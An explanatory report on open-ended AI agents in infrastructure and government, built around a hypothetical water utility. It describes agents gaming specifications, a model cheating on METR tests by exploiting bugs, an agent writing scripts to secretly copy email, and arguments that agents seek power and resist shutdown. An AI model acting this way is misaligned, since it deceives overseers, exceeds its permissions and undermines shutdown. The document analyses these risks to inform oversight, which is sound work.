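# Open-ended AI agents in critical infrastructure and government: deciding whether and how to restrict them

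## What open-ended agents are and where they meet critical infrastructure

An open-ended AI agent is a computer system that receives a broad goal, chooses its own smaller goals to achieve it, and changes its plan as results come in. Developers build most of today's agents on language models, the programs behind chatbots such as ChatGPT. Vendors and research institutes are now developing agents for the electricity grid, and similar proposals can arise in a water system or a government department, where a mistake can interrupt a service that a whole city depends on. Before deciding whether to allow an agent and how tightly to restrict it, the utility, regulator or ministry needs to know what kind of system it is and what it would be connected to.

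### From language model to agent

A language model is a program trained on a very large body of text to predict what text comes next. It can answer a question or complete a half-written computer program. On its own it only produces text, so it cannot open a file, send an email or start a pump.

An agent combines a model with external tools, external data sources, memory and planning workflows, according to *Careful adoption of agentic AI services*, by the Australian Signals Directorate and cyber security agencies in the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom. A tool is any software the model can call on, such as a web search, a database query or a program that sends a command to a machine.

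The harness is the software that connects these parts, and it works in a loop. It sends the model the goal, a description of the available tools and a record of what has happened so far. The model replies with text that names a tool and the input for it, such as a query for last night's pressure readings. The harness runs the tool, adds the result to the record and sends everything back to the model, which picks the next step. The loop ends when the model's reply marks the work as finished, or when the harness reaches a limit on time, money or number of steps. Some agents can also start other agents, called sub-agents, to handle parts of the task.

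The model acts only through the harness. Whoever configures the harness decides which tools the agent has, but a single tool that runs any program the model writes can let the agent do much more than a short list of tools suggests.

### What makes an agent open-ended

An agent is open-ended when a person gives it only a broad or underspecified goal, and the agent chooses its own subgoals and methods and can change both during the work. A subgoal is an intermediate aim that the agent adopts because it expects that aim to serve the goal it was given. Many agents are not open-ended. For example, an agent that copies meter readings from emails into a spreadsheet every Monday has a model, tools and a harness, but its instructions specify what it should do and when it has finished. Open-endedness is a matter of degree, which researchers express as autonomy levels, or grades for how much an agent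 decides and does without a person's involvement.

An objective can be precisely measurable and still underspecified. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners list the pursuit of "underspecified objectives" among the features that distinguish agentic systems from traditional language-model systems. Their example is minimising a server's downtime, a goal that leaves out how to do it and how much of anything else the agent may sacrifice along the way.

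"Open-endedness" also has a separate meaning in AI research, one that comes from the study of artificial life and evolution, and the two are easy to confuse. Hughes, Dennis and colleagues (2024), in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence*, define a system as open-ended when the things it produces, which they call artifacts, are both novel and learnable to some observer. Suppose the observer has seen the artifacts up to time $t$ and tries to predict the one that will appear at a later time $T$, with an expected error of $\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$. The system is novel if there is always some still later artifact, at $T'$, that the observer would predict worse from the same knowledge:

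$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

It is learnable if watching for longer, up to some time $t'$ between $t$ and $T$, makes the prediction better:

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)].$$

A television showing random static is not novel in this sense, because an observer who has learned the statistics of static has nothing left to learn. If somebody keeps switching the television to arbitrary channels, what it shows is not learnable, because the earlier channels don't help predict the next one.

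By this definition AlphaGo, the Go-playing program, was open-ended for human observers, because during training it kept finding play that experts did not foresee but could learn from. But it had one fixed goal, to win at Go, and could only make legal moves, so it was not an open-ended agent in the sense that matters to a utility. Conversely, an agent with a broad goal and a free choice of methods might settle into a routine within a week and never surprise anyone again. It would fail the test that Hughes and colleagues set, but the person who has to approve it should still treat it as open-ended, since nothing holds it to that routine when conditions change. Their 2024 claim that the large models of the day were "not yet open-ended" is about endless discovery and has no bearing on whether an agent built on such a model can choose its own subgoals.

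### Critical infrastructure and its two kinds of computer

The usual American definition of critical infrastructure covers systems and assets, physical or virtual, so vital that losing them would gravely weaken national security, the economy, or public health or safety. It comes from a 2001 statute that remains law, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Critical Infrastructure* (2026). Private companies own and operate much of this infrastructure, so the person who judges a proposal to use an agent will often work for a company rather than the state.

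*Critical Infrastructure Sectors*, the official list from the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA), has 16 entries: chemicals; commercial facilities; communications; critical manufacturing; dams; the defense industrial base; emergency services; energy; financial services; food and agriculture; government services and facilities; healthcare and public health; information technology; nuclear reactors, materials and waste; transportation; and water and wastewater. Government therefore counts as critical infrastructure. There were still 16 sectors in September 2026, when Brown, Brown and White (2026), in *Scope Issues For Cos. To Consider Ahead Of Cyber Rules*, advised companies to work out whether they belong to one, because coming federal rules on reporting cyber incidents are likely to apply to those that do.

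Assets in the same sector can differ widely in how much harm their failure would do. According to the Congressional Research Service, the Department of Homeland Security's list of the country's key assets grew from 160 entries in 2003 to 77,069 in 2006, when it included petting zoos and water parks as well as nuclear power plants. A later, stricter list had 1,404 entries in May 2021, and officials put 88 of them in the most critical class. An agent that books cleaners for a stadium and an agent that opens the gates of a dam would both count as "AI in critical infrastructure", but a rule should not treat them alike.

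The European Union's *Directive (EU) 2022/2557 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2022) defines critical infrastructure as an asset, facility, piece of equipment, network or system, or a part of one, that is necessary to provide an essential service (the European Union Agency for Railways' *Critical infrastructure* reproduces the wording). The American test depends instead on how bad the loss would be for the nation. The European wording has a practical advantage for somebody judging an agent, because it can apply to a single piece of equipment.

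Each of these organisations has two kinds of computer system. Information technology (IT) handles office work such as email, billing, maps and planning studies. Operational technology (OT) monitors or controls physical equipment, and includes pump controllers and the screens and switches of a control room. A mistake in IT can lose money or leak data, while one in OT can burst a pipe or black out a district.

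The office side and the OT side are often connected. In May 2026, CISA urged operators to prepare for a crisis in which they cut their OT off from business systems, outside suppliers and telecommunications networks and keep essential services running in isolation (Collins, 2026, *CISA Launches CI Fortify Initiative to Strengthen Critical Infrastructure Security*). Operators whose OT was already separate would not need to plan for that. So installing an agent on the office side does not by itself keep it away from the equipment.

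### The automation that is already there

Infrastructure has relied for decades on devices that act without a person. A protective relay measures the current on a power line and opens a circuit breaker within a fraction of a second if the current passes a threshold an engineer has chosen. A simple pump controller starts a pump when the water in a tank falls below one level and stops it when the water reaches another. Nobody approves each of these actions, and nobody could approve the relay's, because the fault would wreck the equipment before a person could respond. Acting without a human therefore cannot be the whole objection to an agent, since the same objection would apply to the relay.

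Engineers fixed the relay's objective and possible actions when they designed and installed it. It watches certain measurements and can open a certain breaker, so engineers can write down the conditions under which it should act and test each one. A bad setting or a broken sensor can cause a serious failure, but the relay will either fail to open the breaker or open it at the wrong moment. An agent told to reduce outages on the same line might read the maintenance records, write a program to forecast faults, ask for the relay's threshold to be raised, or do something that none of its operators had thought of. It can take any sequence of actions that its tools allow, and no engineer can list those sequences in advance.

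A system can use machine learning without being an open-ended agent. According to RAND's *AI and the Future of the U.S. Electric Grid*, grid operators already use AI to monitor transmission lines and isolate faults, and other AI systems adjust the heating and cooling of commercial buildings to hold the temperature with less energy. A building controller may have learned its responses from data, and RAND warns that when such a system makes a harmful decision, there may be no way to understand why. This makes it harder to check than a relay. But its designers still set its goal and the actions it can take, so it will not take on billing or rewrite the maintenance plan on its own initiative.

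### Three places an agent could sit

An agent could work in a utility's office IT, advise control-room staff, or command equipment directly. The public record for 2025 and 2026 has the most information on the first use, less on the second, and the least on the third.

Duke Energy, one of the largest American electricity companies, is a clear example of a company using agents in office IT. Its engineers use AI agents from Amazon Web Services (AWS) in interconnection studies, which calculate how connecting a new power plant would affect the grid. According to T&D World's *AWS, Duke Energy Use AI Agents to Accelerate Interconnection Studies*, the agents prepare data and run parts of the analysis, conventional software simulates the physics, and engineers direct the studies and make the final decisions. AWS claims that data preparation fell from about two weeks to hours, but that is one step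 of a long process. American projects that entered operation in 2025 had spent a median of more than five years getting connected. The agents seem to be towards the closed end of the range, since they carry out parts of an established workflow with the models, scripts and standards that the engineers already used.

The closest example to an agent that advises a control room is a planned trial. AZoM's *PNNL Utilizes Neuro-Symbolic AI to Manage Rapid Data Center Loads* reports that the Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, a US government laboratory, will test AWS tools for grid operators in its own operations centre. The tools combine pattern recognition with explicit knowledge of how electricity behaves and could help operators decide, for example, where to shut off power during a wildfire. AZoM does not call them agents, and the tests will take place in a laboratory rather than on a live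 grid.

Other work is at a similar stage. POWER's *AI Is Usually Cast as a Grid Burden* reports that the research awards the US Department of Energy announced in July 2026 included one to the Electric Power Research Institute for a "Scalable Agentic Grid Engine", meant for the local distribution networks that bring power to customers. In November 2026, according to MeriTalk, a manager at Argonne National Laboratory said that a new AI model had analysed grids 4,000 times faster than most utilities can, but he was speaking only of calculations in demonstration projects. Such help is appealing because the plausible futures of a grid can run into the billions and operators today examine a handful, according to a chief scientist at Brookhaven National Laboratory quoted by POWER. We found no documented case of an open-ended agent giving advice in a working control room.

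Searches of news about power grids also found no open-ended agent in direct control of equipment. This is weak evidence that none exists, because the searches did not cover water, gas or transport, and a utility can run a system that no journalist has written about. The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners write that agentic systems "increasingly operate across critical infrastructure and defence sectors", but the statement mentions no specific operator or equipment. Their guidance, which advises organisations to keep agents to low-risk tasks, concerns agents in IT environments.

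Regulators may not know much more. Utility Dive's *AI in the Power Sector* reports that on 17 September 2026 the New York Public Service Commission gave the state's electric, gas and water utilities 60 days to file a complete inventory of their AI uses, which suggests that the commission did not already have one. Even the inventory may not show which systems are open-ended agents, because the commission's definition of an AI system covers anything that makes "predictions, recommendations, or decisions" for objectives that people have set. A program that forecasts outages and an agent that runs substations would both belong on the list, and a reader could not tell them apart unless the utility also stated how much each system decides on its own.

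The same questions apply to a hypothetical water utility with 40 pumping stations and 500,000 customers. Its managers have received a proposal for an AI agent whose only instruction is to keep the pressure within limits at the lowest electricity cost. The proposal does not yet specify whether the agent would advise the control room or command the pumps itself.

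## How an agent sets subgoals and changes its strategy

In most agents built on a language model, the plan is text that the model can rewrite at any step. *Risks and controls for multi-agent systems* (Reid, O'Callaghan and colleagues, 2026) uses "plans" to mean that the agent produces output we would associate with planning if it came from a person, without claiming that the agent thinks as a person does. The same caution applies to "chooses" and "decides".

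### From the goal to the first action

The hypothetical water utility's agent has one instruction: keep the pressure within limits at the lowest electricity cost. The model first has to fill in what the instruction leaves out. "Limits" could mean the legal minimum at a customer's tap, the range in the control room's settings, or the thresholds that set off an alarm. "Lowest cost" could apply to a day or to a year. The model may ask the managers what they meant, but it may also choose an interpretation itself, and the operators won't know which one it chose unless they check.

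The OpenAI white paper *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, by Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues, gives a hypothetical example of an agent misreading a request. A user outside Japan tells the agent to buy supplies for a Japanese cheesecake. It buys an expensive plane ticket to Japan, and the user notices too late to get a refund.

The model then breaks the goal into subgoals. The utility's operators would welcome some, such as forecasting tomorrow's demand from the weather, filling the tanks at night when electricity is cheap, running the most efficient pumps first, and looking for leaks. They would reject others, though. The agent might save electricity by holding the pressure at the bottom of the range, which would leave no margin when a main bursts. It might let the tanks run low when electricity is expensive, even though the fire service may need that water then. It might put off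 repairs because taking an efficient pump out of service raises this month's bill. Or it might request wider alarm thresholds so that more readings count as "within limits", which would be specification gaming (meeting the literal terms of a goal in a way that defeats its purpose).

All of these serve the instruction as written. Operators can tell the good ones from the bad because they know about fires, bursts and repairs, which aren't in the instruction. The managers should add that knowledge to the instruction, but they can only add the cases they think of.

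The agent then puts its subgoals in order. Some have to come before others, since the agent can't draw up a pumping schedule without a demand forecast. The agent chooses the rest of the order, and it will make fewer mistakes if it checks which pumps are out for repair before it changes the schedule rather than afterwards.

Each step of the plan then needs a tool. To get last week's pressures, the agent could query the database, open a spreadsheet that an engineer left on a shared drive, or write a program that contacts the sensors directly. Suppose it queries the database and finds that the pressure at station 12 has read zero since Tuesday. The agent can't tell from the reading alone whether a sensor has failed or a district has no water. It might compare the neighbouring stations, alert the control room, or drop station 12 from its calculation. Any of these would be strategy adaptation,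 and the managers didn't choose among them when they approved the goal. Shavit and colleagues include this in their definition of an agentic system, which keeps taking actions that contribute to its goals although nobody has specified its behaviour in advance.

Finally, the model has to judge whether the work is finished. A task like "book a flight" ends when the airline confirms the booking, but "keep the pressure within limits" never ends, so the agent must either run until someone stops it or treat a milestone, such as issuing tomorrow's schedule, as the end. It can also stop too soon, for example by reporting success because the schedule file exists, without checking that the pumps followed the schedule.

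### Sub-agents, memory and training

If the harness lets an agent start a sub-agent, the first agent writes a goal for the second, which runs its own loop and sends back a result. Feng, McDonald and Zhang (2025) define an agent's user in *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* as whoever makes the initial request, whether human or AI. In their example, a person asks a chatbot a medical question, and the chatbot becomes a user itself when it asks a specialist medical agent a question. So when a vendor promises that "the user approves every major action", the utility should ask whether that user is a person.

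An agent can also leave out information when it delegates a task. The utility's main agent might tell a sub-agent to cut station 12's electricity use but not mention the pressure limits. The sub-agent would then work without those limits, even though the managers wrote them into the original goal.

An agent's memory during a task is mostly the record that the harness sends back at each step. A model can take in only a limited amount of text at once (its context window), so on a long job the harness has to shorten or drop the older parts. Reid and colleagues note that models tend to lose track of the task over longer contexts even before reaching that limit. Newer agents also keep files. *From Chatbot to Digital Colleague* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) describes a shift to persistent workspaces, where documents, logs and reusable procedures carry over from one task to the next. This helps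 an agent pick up where it left off, but it can also preserve mistakes. If the agent writes "station 12's sensor is unreliable, ignore it" in March, it may still ignore the sensor in July, even if a technician has since replaced it.

An agent can set subgoals and change its strategy without any change to its model's parameters, the very large set of numbers that determine how the model responds to a given text. Training sets these parameters. They normally stay fixed while the agent works, so the model behaves differently only because its input text has changed. Zhang and colleagues give the example of GPT-3, an early OpenAI model, which could pick up a new task from a few examples in its instructions while its parameters stayed the same.

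One common way to train a model is reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards. The model attempts tasks that a program can check, and the developer adjusts the model's parameters to make successful attempts more likely. Reid and colleagues credit techniques of this kind with much of today's agents' ability to plan and use tools.

A buyer who confuses the two kinds of change will ask for the wrong guarantee. Even if the utility makes the vendor promise not to replace the model without notice, the agent could still behave differently in July than in March because its files, its tools and the state of the network have all changed.

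### The four decisions a utility can hand over

When a utility approves an agent, it lets the agent make some or all of four decisions: which subgoals to pursue, how to pursue them, when to change course and when to stop. The utility can choose which of these to hand over.

The managers could set the subgoals themselves, such as having the tanks full by 6 a.m., and let the agent choose which pumps to run. Or they could let the agent look for any way to save electricity, but only allow it to read data and write recommendations. The second arrangement is probably safer, even though it sounds bolder, because a bad recommendation does no damage until somebody acts on it.

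An agent can use the means available to it to pursue new subgoals of its own. If managers assign the subgoal "fill the tanks by 6 a.m." and one of the agent's tools runs any program it writes, the agent could adopt further subgoals, such as finding the password to a pump controller it was never meant to use. The managers may believe they control all the subgoals when they control only the first.

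Leaving changes of strategy to a human operator slows the response to problems. If a pump fails at 3 a.m., an agent that is free to adapt can use other pumps at once, while one that has to wait for an operator may leave the tanks half empty. This drawback is greatest at night and in emergencies, when few people are free to answer. However, the agent's information is also least reliable in an emergency, because floods and power cuts disable sensors.

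Proposals tend to describe what an agent will do but not when it will stop, so the decision to stop is easy to overlook. If a goal has no natural end, the utility has to specify when the agent's authority ends, or it leaves that decision to the agent by default.

### Why nobody can list the plans in advance

A little arithmetic shows why an engineer can't list an agent's possible actions as she could a protective relay's. If the agent has 10 available actions at each step and takes 20 steps, the number of possible sequences is

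$$10 \times 10 \times \cdots \times 10 = 10^{20}.$$

A computer that checked a billion sequences every second would need more than 3,000 years to check them all. The assumption of 10 actions is also low. If each of the utility's 40 stations had a single pump that could only be on or off, there would be $2^{40}$, or about 1.1 trillion, possible settings at every step. An agent that can write its own programs has no fixed list of actions.

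Most of those sequences are harmless, and many differ only in trivial ways. Utilities also routinely buy ordinary software that can pass through far more states than anyone could test. Engineers can instead establish a property that holds for every sequence. A relief valve, for example, opens above a certain pressure no matter which pumps caused it, so nobody has to predict the order in which they started. There are therefore too many sequences to list and approve individually, but other kinds of approval are still possible.

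Limits on single actions can miss harmful combinations. Closing one valve on a looped water main may have no effect, because water still arrives from the other side, but closing a second valve cuts off the district between them. A rule can forbid this combination only if someone has noticed it. A proposal to regulate agents by their sequences of actions has the same limitation.

### How errors build up and how agents recover

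Long plans also give an agent more chances to go wrong. If each step succeeds with probability $p$, the steps are independent and a single failure ruins the task, then $n$ steps all succeed with probability $p^n$. For 100 steps at 99% reliability,

$$0.99^{100} \approx 0.37,$$

so an agent that is right 99 times in 100 finishes the job only about 37% of the time. To finish 90% of the time, it would need to be right at about 999 steps in 1,000.

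Real agents do better than this formula when they notice a mistake and repair it. Suppose the agent still makes an error at 1% of its steps but catches and repairs a share $r$ of them. The chance of finishing becomes

$$\left(1 - 0.01\,(1-r)\right)^{100},$$

which is about 61% if it repairs half of its errors and about 90% if it repairs nine in ten. Good repair therefore helps as much as a tenfold cut in the number of mistakes. The measurements point the same way. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* found that agents' progress on longer tasks seemed to come mainly from greater reliability and a better ability to adapt to mistakes, along with better reasoning and use of tools.

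Assuming that steps are independent can also make the agent look more reliable than it is. If it misreads "limits" at the start, it will carry out the wrong plan even if it makes no mistakes in the next hundred steps. Reid and colleagues identify long-range planning as one of the areas where agents struggle most, because nothing shows whether a plan was the best one and early errors compound with every later step.

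An agent can repair its strategy only if it gets a signal that something is wrong. Software provides one quickly, since a faulty program usually crashes or fails a test, which is why Reid and colleagues call software engineering the exception rather than the rule. In a water network, pressure readings come back in seconds, but the electricity bill takes weeks, and the damage from repeated pressure surges may take years to appear as a burst pipe. The agent can correct problems that show up in the readings, but it will detect almost none of the wear on the pipes.

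Some mistakes can't be undone, such as letting a district drink contaminated water. An agent writing software can delete a bad file and start again, so a high repair rate on software tasks is weak evidence of how well an agent would recover from mistakes in the utility's pumping stations.

### How long a task agents can finish

The best-known measurements are in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, from a research organisation in Berkeley. METR pays skilled professionals to do a set of tasks and times them. It then runs AI agents on the same tasks and fits a curve that predicts an agent's chance of success from the time a person needs. A standard way to write such a curve is

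$$P(t) = \frac{1}{1 + (t/h)^{\beta}},$$

where $t$ is the time the task takes a person and $\beta$ describes how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When $t = h$ the chance is exactly one half, so $h$ is the 50% time horizon. The 80% horizon is the shorter task length at which the curve passes through 80%. A horizon measures how hard the tasks are and not how long the agent runs, because agents typically finish the tasks they can do several times faster than people.

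On these tests, Claude Mythos Preview, an Anthropic model from early 2026, had a 50% horizon of at least 16 hours, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI's new flagship model GPT-5.6 Sol cheats on software tests*. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam read its 80% horizon from METR's chart as about 4 hours. The drop can be proportionally much larger. METR's first result for the earlier Claude Opus 4.5 was 4 hours 49 minutes at 50% and 27 minutes at 80%, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 can tackle some tasks lasting nearly five hours*.

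Infrastructure needs reliability far above 80%. If we extend the curve from those two Opus 4.5 figures to 99%, the horizon is about seven seconds. This is our own extrapolation, and it goes too far outside the data to be reliable. METR doesn't publish a 99% horizon, because measuring one would take many more very short tasks, and a few faulty tasks could distort the result. Still, the extrapolation shows that a 50% horizon of several hours implies little about near-perfect reliability.

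The figures for the strongest models are also very uncertain:

- Only five of the 228 tasks were designed to take 16 hours or more, The Decoder reports, and METR calls its measurements above that length unreliable.
- For Claude Opus 4.6 the estimate was 12 hours, but the confidence interval ran from 5 to 66 hours, according to Lee (2026), in *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance*.
- OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol exploited bugs in the test environment and extracted hidden solutions. Its horizon was anywhere from 11.3 to over 270 hours depending on how METR counted the cheating, and METR considered none of these values reliable, as The Decoder reports.

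Independent re-analyses support METR's time horizon trend more than the individual horizon estimates. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation of the analysis, but that a systematic error in the human completion times could shift the horizons themselves by a factor of 2.3 either way. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that going from 3-minute to 30-minute tasks is much easier for an AI than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. An agent's rapid progress on short tasks is therefore a poor predictor of how soon it will manage long ones.

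A more basic limit is that most of METR's tasks are self-contained problems in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, with success criteria that a program can check. METR's newest evaluation, published on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), added much longer tasks and some more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). When models had to design new tests for AI systems, METR's staff judged none of the results useful. This result is more relevant to open-ended agents than the headline time horizons are, because deciding what is worth testing is closer to choosing subgoals than fixing a program is.

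Figures from real work are lower as well. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) reports that in October 2026 the company's agents completed an estimated 46% of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23% in March, and 35% of those that would take four to eight hours. Success rates varied with the kind of work, from 79% for monitoring training runs to 25% for writing code for the systems that serve OpenAI's models. Infobae's *OpenAI reveló que sus agentes de inteligencia artificial ya completan* (2026) notes OpenAI's warning that some of the improvement may reflect changes in which tasks researchers chose to delegate.

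Naam calculates from such company data that the 80% horizon on real tasks is about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI, the latter after an adjustment in the agents' favour. He argues that the METR chart is badly misleading about real work. Part of the gap arises because METR times people who are new to the task. Naam mentions an estimate that an expert in the field might be up to ten times faster. Such an expert could finish a 4-hour METR task in 24 minutes, which is not far from OpenAI's 16. But OpenAI's October figures come from newer models than the one behind the 4-hour figure, so the use of newcomers' times probably doesn't explain the whole gap. We think a utility should give the company data more weight than the benchmark, because its own work is messy too.

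Consistency matters as much as task length. ShellBench, a new test of everyday personal tasks such as paying bills, runs each task three times under identical conditions. The best model, OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, succeeded in all three runs on fewer than half of the tasks, according to UA.News' *AI agents failed over a third of everyday tasks*. About 10% of the attempts that produced broadly the right result still broke at least one safety requirement, and checking only the final result would have missed these violations. One Meta model scored 56% in one harness and 38.1% in another, so a vendor's score for a model is weak evidence about an agent that runs the same model in a different harness.

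It isn't obvious how long the water utility's task is. METR counts a thousand separate one-hour maths problems as a one-hour task done a thousand times. Running the pumps is partly like that, since the agent would decide afresh each hour which ones to run. If it got 99% of a year's 8,760 hourly decisions right, it would still get about 88 wrong. Whether that is tolerable depends on how the mistakes affect customers, which a time horizon doesn't measure.

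### Five levels of autonomy

Feng and colleagues distinguish five levels of autonomy, based on the user's role. They define autonomy as how far a developer has designed an agent to operate without its user's involvement. The last column applies the levels to the hypothetical water utility.

| Level | The person's role | How the work proceeds | At the water utility |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The person plans and calls on the agent for help | An engineer writes the pumping schedule and gets a demand forecast from the agent |
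| 2 | Collaborator | Both plan and do the work; the person can edit the plan or take over at any time | The agent drafts the schedule and the control room edits it and takes on some of the work |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent leads and seeks advice; the person may be unable to take over directly | The agent runs the pumps and consults operators about priorities |
| 4 | Approver | The agent contacts the person only when it is stuck, lacks a password or needs consent for a consequential action | The agent runs the pumps and needs consent to shut a station |
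| 5 | Observer | The person can read the logs and use an emergency off-switch | The agent runs the pumps and operators watch |

Their main claim is that autonomy is a design choice, separate from the agent's capability. To show this, they describe how one agent, with the same model, tools, computer and research question, would work at each level of autonomy. At level 2, the user edits the agent's plan and does the data analysis themselves. At level 4, the agent settles the plan alone and asks the user to provide passwords and confirm the report's format. At level 5, it delivers the finished report.

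When negotiating with a vendor, the utility can ask for the same model at level 2, even if the vendor presents full autonomy as an inherent feature of a powerful model. Feng and colleagues accept that the risks of level 5 may outweigh the benefits in most cases. They see a case for it where the work is too complex for people to follow and their involvement would only add errors, or where the agent operates in a closed environment such as a simulation.

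In practice the separation is less clean than the definition suggests. Feng and colleagues propose grading an agent by running it on test tasks without help, then adding human involvement in stages until it reaches a required score. An agent that succeeds alone gets level 5. But an unreliable agent with no approval points would need help to pass and so receive a lower grade, even though nothing in its design makes it wait for anyone. Low reliability with no approval points is the worst combination for a utility, and the lower grade would make the agent look cautious. It would be better to base the level on what the harness enforces and to measure reliability separately.

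The level also doesn't measure what the agent can reach. Feng and colleagues treat that as a separate property, which they call agency. Their example of high autonomy and low agency is an agent that runs all day without supervision but can only use a calculator. Similarly, an agent that wrote the water utility a report on electricity costs every night, with nobody involved, would be at level 5 but couldn't start a pump. A level 3 agent with access to the pump controllers could do far more damage.

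The utility's proposal sets a goal for the agent but gives the operators no role. If the agent commands the pumps, the proposal as written is level 5, or level 4 if the vendor adds a list of actions that need consent. If the agent advises the control room, the managers could run it at level 2, where it would draft a schedule each afternoon for the operators to change. The managers would lose the agent's quick response to a failed pump at 3 a.m., but simple controllers that start a pump when a tank runs low already provide some of that protection.

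## How self-chosen subgoals go wrong

An agent's subgoals can lead to harm in four ways. The agent can misread the goal. It can satisfy the goal's wording while defeating its purpose. It can pursue an unintended goal it learned in training. And it can adopt subgoals that would help with almost any goal, such as keeping its access to a system or avoiding shutdown. A utility needs to tell these apart because a remedy for one may not work for another.

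### Four failures on one server

The Australian Signals Directorate and its partners give the example of an agent whose job is to maximise a system's uptime, the share of time it is running. Security updates require reboots, which reduce uptime, so the agent might disable the updates. Uptime would improve, but the system would become easier to attack. The agencies call this specification gaming.

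The same agent could also misread its goal, taking "the system" to mean every machine on the network and restarting an old server that staff had switched off on purpose. One more sentence in the instruction would have prevented this. Adding "leave the updates on" would do less to prevent specification gaming, because the agent could raise the same number another way, such as by postponing the reboots. The organisation would have to change what it measures, perhaps by counting any server without current updates as down.

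A goal learned wrongly in training is harder to fix, because the mistake is in the model's parameters and rewording a request can't reliably correct it. In *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning*, Langosco, Koch and colleagues (2022) trained an agent to play a simple video game that rewarded it for reaching a coin. During training the coin was always at the right-hand end of the level. When the researchers moved it, the agent still ran skilfully to the right-hand end and often ignored the coin. Going right had earned the same reward as getting the coin throughout training, so the agent learned the wrong goal even though the reward was correct and there was no instruction to misread.

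Such mistakes are hard to prove in a language model because nobody can simply read its goals off its parameters. OpenAI disclosed a possible case on 18 November 2026, according to Hindustan Times' *‘Significant loss of control’*. After a context reset, an agent wrote scripts to secretly copy outgoing email to an unauthorised recipient, but never ran them. OpenAI suspects that training models to resist malicious instructions may have caused this, but is uncertain.

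Specification gaming during training can also become a habit. *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026) quotes the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, who argues that when a scoring program fails to detect that a model has cheated, it rewards the model and makes it more likely to cheat again.

Finally, the server agent might create a second administrator account so that nobody can lock it out. It may have understood its goal perfectly. An agent with a very different job would have the same reason to create the account.

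Someone who sees only the harmful action often can't tell which route led to it. A useful test is to state the goal and its limits more clearly and run the agent again. If the behaviour stops, the agent had probably misread what its operator wanted.

### Why keeping access helps with almost any goal

Steve Omohundro (2008) argued in *The Basic AI Drives* that even a robot built only to play chess would resist being turned off, copy itself to other machines and acquire resources, unless its designers took special care. The robot would resist being turned off even if it had no fear of death, as long as it predicted that it could not win games while off and chose the actions that lead to more wins.

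Nick Bostrom generalized this in *The Superintelligent Will* (2012). He argued that agents with very different final goals have reason to pursue some of the same intermediate goals, a claim known as instrumental convergence. His examples include staying in operation, keeping the same final goal, becoming more capable and gaining resources. There are exceptions. For example, an agent whose goal is to switch itself off at noon has no reason to make a backup copy of itself.

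Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021), in *Optimal Policies Tend to Seek Power*, turned part of the argument into a theorem. Here is a simple case. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one final state, or keep running, which lets it reach any of $k$ other final states and stay there. The agent cares only about where it ends up. Give each of the $k+1$ states a random value, independently and from the same continuous distribution. Each state is equally likely to have the highest value, so the chance that shutting down is the best choice is

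$$\frac{1}{k+1}.$$

With nine alternatives, the chance that the agent chooses shutdown is 10%, and with 999 it is 0.1%. The agent usually chooses something else because shutdown is one option among many, even though the calculation gives shutdown no penalty.

The theorem itself doesn't require independent random values. It takes any assignment of rewards to states and considers every way of shuffling those rewards among the states. If the options that follow one action include a copy of the options that follow another, at least as many shuffles favour the action with more options. Turner and colleagues define the power of a state $s$ as the agent's average ability to obtain reward from there:

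$$\mathrm{POWER}(s) = \frac{1-\gamma}{\gamma}\,\mathbb{E}_R\left[V^*_R(s) - R(s)\right].$$

Here $R$ is a reward function drawn from a chosen distribution, and $V^*_R(s)$ is the highest total reward an agent could collect starting from $s$, with each later step counting less by a factor of $\gamma$. The definition subtracts $R(s)$, the reward for being in $s$, because the agent is already there and can't change that reward.

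The assumptions are strong. The environment has a finite number of states, and the agent always knows which one it is in. The agent acts optimally, meaning no other way of acting would earn it more reward. For the shutdown result, it must also give a great deal of weight to rewards in the distant future. The theorem also counts every shuffle of the rewards equally, although developers don't choose rewards by shuffling them.

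These assumptions fit a trained language model poorly. Such a model doesn't compute an optimal policy and may have no single goal that lasts from one task to the next. Turner himself argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* (2022) that reinforcement learning uses reward to adjust a model's parameters, and that this need not produce a model that aims at reward. In *Instrumental Divergence* (2024), J. Dmitri Gallow doubted much of the argument even for ideally rational agents. He considered agents with randomly selected desires and found a bias towards preserving those desires and keeping later choices open, but none towards the other subgoals on Bostrom's list.

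Two papers respond to the objection about trained models. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) drops the assumption of optimal behaviour and obtains a similar result for any decision-maker that people can redirect towards many different outcomes. *Power-seeking can be probable and predictive for trained agents* (Krakovna and Kramár, 2023) extends the argument to agents that learn one of the many goals consistent with their training, though it too needs simplifying assumptions.

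For a utility, the most relevant reply is that an agent doesn't need a lasting goal of its own. Its user gives it a goal, and a capable model can work out, as a person could, that it won't finish the job if it loses its access. What it does then depends on how it weighs the task against the limits on it. A theorem can't settle that for a particular model, so it has to be tested by experiment.

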